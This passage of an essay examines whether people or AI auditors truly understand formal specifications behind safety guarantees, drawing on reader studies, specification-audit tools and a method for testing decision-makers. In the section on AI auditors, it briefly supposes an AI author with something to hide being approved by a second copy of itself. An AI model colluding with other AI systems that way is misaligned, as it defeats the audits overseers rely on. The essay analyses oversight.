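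But the technician can't tell whether the list is complete. Suppose the railway measures the brakes on level track and then moves the train to a line that drops one metre in every hundred. Gravity now reduces the braking rate by about 0.1 m/s². The train still passes all four checks on the test track, but in the worst case it needs about 1,102 metres to stop from an indicated 40 m/s, and the computer allows 985. Only someone who knows that the model leaves out slopes could foresee this. So the people who draw up the list and decide where it applies need to understand the model, even though those who work through it don't.

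### When trust in others is justified

A passenger who knows nothing about braking rates can reasonably board a train because the railway employs engineers, a regulator examines their work, and investigators publish the causes of accidents. The words "or someone they trust" allow for this, so the argument does not support the claim that every user must understand the model.

The chain of trust behind a formal guarantee has to end with someone who understands the model. The Nimrod's independent adviser supported the safety case without having read the reports. Another reviewer who hadn't read them would have made the safety case look stronger without making the aircraft safer.

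An expert's knowledge makes a system safer only if it affects the decision. Boeing kept its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS even though one of its own test pilots had found reason to doubt it.

Nobody understands every part of an airliner, so the knowledge also has to be divided. Brake specialists can vouch for the braking rate and software engineers for the delay. But at least one person has to know how the parts fit together, because if one team assumes dry rails and another assumes wet ones, their combined theorem may be vacuous even if each team understands its own tests perfectly.

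### How well people read specifications

All this assumes that the people who ultimately rely on a guarantee can tell what its formal statement means. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They used specifications written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities over time, such as "the speed stays below 40 m/s for the next minute".

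Each participant saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a specification that restricted how the blue team could move. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

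In each case, some participants saw a formula, while others saw the same condition in indented English or as a decision tree. They liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed such specifications are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

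In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to do better. They gave 55 adults a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Before answering, some participants had to draw either three winning paths for the robot to call a specification valid, or one permitted path that lost to call it invalid. Drawing roughly doubled the time they spent, but their scores were not significantly better. They scored 66% without feedback from the computer and 67% with it, compared with 62% for those who drew nothing.

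Three winning paths are little evidence that a specification guarantees a win, since a single losing path would disprove it. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules prevented it.

Most of these participants were volunteers from the general public who had learned the notation minutes earlier. Signalling engineers know their notation and their trains, so the scores don't show how often professional reviewers make mistakes. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its 86 participants all knew the programming language Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw short functions with assertions, which are lines of code that check a function's result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old AI systems, had written the assertions.

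The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Years of experience made no measurable difference. In one example, a function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the faulty assertion required 1, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault.

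More reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. If five people each had an independent 49% chance of spotting a fault, all five would miss it only about 3.5% of the time. If they each had a 10% chance, all five would miss it 59% of the time. The 10% is rough, since each assertion had only about 14 readers on average, but extra reviewers clearly help least with the faults that are hardest to see.

Kaufman and colleagues found that explanations in plain English didn't help people judge assertions more accurately. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This gives some reason to doubt results such as those in *SpecSyn* (2026), where 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, because a reader can like a specification without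 noticing what is wrong with it.

Slow, expert reading appears to work much better. In *AuXSpec* (2026), an author with Lean experience compared 300 formal problems with their written descriptions. Fourteen specifications were wrong, and the review caught 12 of them. For nine of those, a theorem had already been proved about the wrong statement. The other two errors were found only when someone tried to prove a theorem. The review relied on a single reader who had helped create the collection, and the count excludes errors that neither method found. Still, the result is good evidence that a careful specialist can find mistakes that a proof checker can't.

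### AI systems as auditors

The case for handing this work to AI systems starts with how often people get specifications wrong. CLEVER is a collection of 161 small programming tasks, each with an English description and a human-written Lean specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit all the tasks and found errors in 80 of the specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. An earlier automated check had flagged only 18 tasks. In 13 further tasks, the English description had more than one reasonable reading, so a specification could be correct and still not be what its author wanted.

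Not knowing a specification's purpose seems to help a reader check it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second to compare the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first item of a list, and the specification has the right general form but removes the last item. A reader who expects the first item to be removed may miss the error, but the translating model has only the specification to go by.

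Their tests included 182 mismatches between requirements and specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted the program in every case, because each program met its faulty specification. The two-step method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the good specifications. In tests with three other languages, it rejected up to 22% of the good ones. Most of these mismatches came from deliberate changes to correct examples, so natural mistakes could be harder to catch.

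These methods compare one text with another, so they can show that a braking specification doesn't match its description, but not that the brakes deliver 0.9 m/s². An AI system that knows railways might well notice that the model contains no slopes, and might read the brake-test records more thoroughly than any engineer would. But anyone who relies on its judgement still has to trust that the records are genuine, and somebody or something has to stop real trains to produce them.

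The auditor may also miss the same errors as the author. *CausalSmith* (2026), a system in which AI agents prove statistical results about cause and effect, has two separate AI models recheck every statement without seeing the earlier review. This is sensible, but separate models may still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, as separate human teams often do. If the author is an AI system with something to hide, a second copy of it may have the same reason to approve the formal model.

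The one who understands the model does not have to be human. A railway could plant faults in 300 models and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor found them all, the railway could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults like these. The railway would then be trusting the auditor on its record, much as a passenger trusts an engineer. This is a serious reply to the argument, and it may already be enough for routine comparisons between a description and a specification.

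The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as "faults like these". Planting realistic faults takes someone who understands the models, and nobody would have planted the Spectre vulnerability in a processor model before anyone had thought of the attack. People also have to decide how many overruns are acceptable, which knowledge of the brakes can't settle. Delegating to AI systems could greatly reduce the number of models people have to read, but people would still have to test the auditors and decide what the machines should do.

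### ARIA's tools for human reviewers

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which she thinks people need to understand and audit carefully. Google's proofs about the Signal protocol, for example, depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. Few people could read that much formal text as carefully as the *AuXSpec* reviewer read 300 short problems.

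ARIA therefore wants software that helps a small team steer and audit the work of many AI agents. Some of the planned tools would help people state what they want, including things they know but have never written down. Others would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, direct reviewers to the most important decisions, and record where each choice came from.

Counterexamples seem more promising than explanations. In the grid game, a computer could have searched for a permitted path that loses and shown it to the player, which would have given them the answer. Hurley and colleagues suggest research on showing people such cases automatically. But a computer can search for a losing path only because the game has written rules for winning. A tool could point out that the braking model contains no slopes only if it had information about railways that isn't in the model.

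Reviewers could also have less to read. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions. For the train, a reviewer could focus on checking whether each symbol in v² ≤ 2b(m − x) means what it should, instead of going through every command the computer might give. The paper leaves open how to measure whether AI-written specifications are good enough.

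ARIA has two further concerns that better reading wouldn't solve. First, a regulator who didn't take part in the work needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system under review. Second, specifications contain decisions about acceptable risk, and Ammann wants methods that let the people affected discuss those decisions. Even an expert who understands a model completely may have no right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

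### Testing the person who decides

Now that AI systems can write safety cases, a long and well-written one is weaker evidence than it used to be that its authors understand their system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose testing the decision-maker's understanding instead, using a method that builds on Assurance 2.0.

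The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right question to decide. They have to show five abilities for each. The table applies these abilities to someone who approves the braking guarantee.

| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Explain | Tell a colleague why the train stops in time, so that the colleague can repeat the argument without help |
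| Reason | Trace the figure of 985 metres back to the theorem and the brake tests |
| Predict | Say what happens if the delay grows from one second to two (the train needs 41 metres more) |
| Challenge | Find an error that someone has planted in the safety case |
| Revise | Say what must change if the brakes deliver only 0.7 m/s² in autumn (the distance rises to about 1,252 metres, or the train must run more slowly) |

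A prediction counts only if the decision-maker records it before seeing the answer. Such a prediction is a much better test than asking people whether they feel confident, because the programmers who accepted faulty assertions also felt confident.

Barrett and colleagues let decision-makers rely on other people for parts of the case they can't defend themselves, but they have to say which parts those are and justify their trust. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The official who approves the train needn't know how KeYmaera X rearranges formulas, but has a reason not to sign if they don't know where the 0.9 m/s² came from and can't name anyone who has checked it.

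People using the method also look for simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision, an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For instance, the braking model treats the train as a single point. That is true enough for deciding whether the front of the train passes m, but not whether the last carriage has cleared a junction, which depends on the train's length.

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI system to write the robots' software. They began with DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 and examined four of its simplifications, including the assumption that stealth in an AI system is equivalent to stealth in a person. None qualified as true enough. The team gave up trying to justify the system's use and instead considered whether the company should pay for more safety work.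 In a second, much shorter trial, they sketched how the method might apply to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Nobody has taken the tests yet. The team had no evidence about the new safety controls, and it hadn't written the test of whether a decision-maker can revise the safety argument. The method's developers also ran the trial. The trial is good evidence that the method raises useful questions, but it provides no evidence that people who pass the tests make better decisions. One participant was wary of their own confidence and said that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

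The strongest case is for requiring the person who approves a system to know which assumptions the decision depends on and who has checked them, but not to be able to reconstruct the proof. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of trust, in which a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Their tests offer part of an answer. An executive who can't follow the braking theorem can still ask whether the engineers found the planted error and correctly predicted the effect of a longer delay.
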